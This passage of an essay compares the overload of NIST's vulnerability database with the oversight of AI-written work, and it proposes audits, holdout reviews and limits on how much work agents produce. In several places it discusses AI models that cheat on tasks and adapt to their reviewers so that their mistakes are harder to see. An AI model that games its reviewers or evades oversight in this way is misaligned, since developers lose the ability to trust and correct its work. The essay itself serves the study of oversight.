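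*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that found OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. This is good news if the testers judged the models by what they did, but a test that relies on what models write could show the same improvement for the reason Google found. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, which could help developers remove the cause of cheating instead of its visible signs.

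People who report software flaws also adapt to reviewers. curl's bug bounty attracted worthless reports, and a CNA can improve its standing with NIST by copying NIST's scoring habits. But a reporter learns from a handful of verdicts and changes only their own reports, while a training run can use many thousands of verdicts, and every copy of the resulting model has the same habits.

The NVD's main warning applies more strongly to AI training, because a model can adapt to its reviewers. When NIST cut the time analysts were expected to spend on each record, the worst likely result was more mistakes in those records. A developer who cuts review time during training may also get a model whose mistakes are harder to see. Error rates that reviewers measured on an earlier version become less useful, so developers should measure *d* again after each round of training. They should also keep some careful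 reviews out of the training data, so that the model cannot learn what those reviewers miss.

### Many outputs never face a real test

Vulnerability managers can check their priorities against the flaws that attackers actually use, although this evidence is late and incomplete. Without it, nobody could tell how poorly a severity threshold picks out those flaws, and EPSS could not exist.

Some AI outputs get a similar test. If an AI agent writes faulty code for a payment system, customers will probably complain. But if a model recommends one research project over another, the company may never try the rejected one and so never learn whether the advice was good.

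METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, faces this problem when it measures what they can do. Its best-known measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that public models now reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. The time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months.

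Models are also improving on work that is hard to score, but the improvement is harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its employees considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both results depend on human opinion, since no later event will show which philosophical argument was best, so they are more like CVSS scores than records of exploitation.

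Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports faster progress on three metrics, concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautions that harder-to-verify work may not have sped up as much. If so, the extra output is mainly in areas where programs can do some of the checking, which makes oversight easier than if output had grown equally fast everywhere.

Even when work on a task can be checked, measuring the task's difficulty costs money because METR needs skilled people to do it. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people do each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours and could easily cost over $1 million. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will be about ten times as long in a year, or 270 hours. Two attempts at each of 50 tasks of that length would take 27,000 hours. By contrast, attackers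 show which flaws matter by exploiting them, which costs NIST nothing but costs the victims a great deal.

Exploitation is an imperfect test too, and AI developers can create follow-up tests, as in the Swedish screening trial. A company could check a random sample of its models' research advice after a year to see whether it had worked. The results would be valuable, but the company would probably have replaced the model by then.

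The lessons from KEV and EPSS do not apply to outputs that never get a test of this kind, because there is no list of past harm to consult or to train a prediction model on. The evidence on disagreement between experts matters more for these outputs, since they can only be judged by expert opinion. The lessons about ranking still hold for code and other work whose failures eventually show.

### A developer can slow down

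NIST can decide how much work to do on each CVE, but it can't refuse any. If a developer's AI agents write more than its reviewers can read, the developer can run fewer agents.

NIST can't control how many vulnerability reports arrive, but an AI developer can control how many code changes its agents write, so a review backlog is partly the developer's choice. If its reviewers can carefully read 50 changes a day, the developer can send them 40, which keeps them about 80% busy and waits short. If it lets its agents write 1,000 a day anyway, the other 960 will either wait or go out unread.

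Unreviewed changes may not show up as a backlog. If company rules don't require a review, an unread change doesn't count as waiting for one, just as records that NIST marked "Not Scheduled" no longer counted as part of its backlog. The share of output that someone has checked is therefore a better measure of oversight than the size of the backlog.

However, a company that slowed its research to the pace at which people could check it might fall behind its competitors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarizes METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing roughly twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's own contribution to research probably accounts for most of the speedup, so the slower company might lose much of that gain.

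An invented game shows how this affects the decision. Two companies each choose whether to review all their AI-written work. A company that skips reviews loses 2 units to mistakes. If only one company skips them, it also takes 3 units of business from the other. The table shows the first company's result.

| | Competitor reviews | Competitor skips |
|---|---|---|
| Company reviews | 0 | −3 |
| Company skips | +1 | −2 |

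The company does one unit better by skipping reviews, whatever its competitor does. The competitor has the same reason to skip, so both end up at −2, although both would be better off at 0. If mistakes cost each company 4 units instead of 2, reviewing would be better whatever the competitor did. Much of the harm from a bad AI system may fall on other people, so a company can face a cost of 2 when the full cost is 4. Making companies pay for that harm, or requiring all of them to review, would change the result.

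In real competition, some customers will pay more for work that someone has checked, which reduces the reward for skipping reviews, though they often can't tell whether the work was checked. Mowshowitz considers the current pace extremely dangerous but stresses that it isn't inevitable, since the companies could choose to stop or others could stop them.

The contrast with vulnerability databases also has limits. NIST narrowed its task in April 2026, and curl closed its reporting channels for a month. A developer also loses some control once customers use its model, because the customers decide how much work to give it and whether to slow down.

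The NVD's history is a weaker guide to what will happen in AI oversight because an AI company controls how much work its agents produce, so it doesn't have to repeat that history. That control also makes the volume of work a poor excuse for falling behind. Harold Booth could reasonably say that NIST couldn't keep up with reports it had not asked for, but a developer that falls behind its own agents has chosen to let them run, even if competition made it hard to choose otherwise.

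### Few outsiders can see the outputs

Much of the evidence on the NVD's problems comes from outsiders, such as Bos and Zhang's team, who used public records. They didn't need NIST's permission, and anyone can check their figures by repeating the work.

Only the developer or the user sees most AI outputs. A user may find that an answer is wrong, but usually can't find out whether other people got the same wrong answer. Private chatbot conversations have no equivalent of a CVE identifier to link them. Outsiders know about the accidents with written reasoning only because Google and Anthropic chose to report them.

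Developers sometimes let an outside organization examine information the public can't see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an example. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published version, and METR had the right to disclose that this had happened and whether its findings depended on the missing information. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other AI developers move faster, so competition affects what outsiders can check as well as how quickly companies work.

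METR also published a table of which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what they are missing, much as an NVD user can see that a record has no product list. But METR writes that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain how to combine it. When two experts score the same CVE differently, a third can read the record and try to find out why, but nobody can do that for the hidden evidence without Anthropic's permission.

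Public records don't guarantee good checking. Dozens of invented CVEs from one repository got into the system, and researchers largely overlooked disagreements over CVSS scores for years. There are also good reasons to keep some AI outputs private, such as customers' medical questions or details of unpatched flaws.

Still, the NVD's experience suggests that outsiders will find errors that an overloaded team misses or doesn't report. This doesn't apply to outputs that no outsider can see, and it applies less to assessments like METR's, where one outside team sees the evidence and others have to trust its interpretation. A developer's own figures for its error rate therefore deserve less confidence than NIST's, even if the developer's reviewers are just as careful.

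Developers could narrow this gap without publishing the outputs. An outside auditor could draw the random sample, so that the company couldn't choose which cases are reviewed. The company could also publish a hash of each audit result as soon as reviewers record it, as Anthropic does for its vulnerability findings. The auditor could later use the hashes to confirm that nobody had changed the results or dropped the bad ones.
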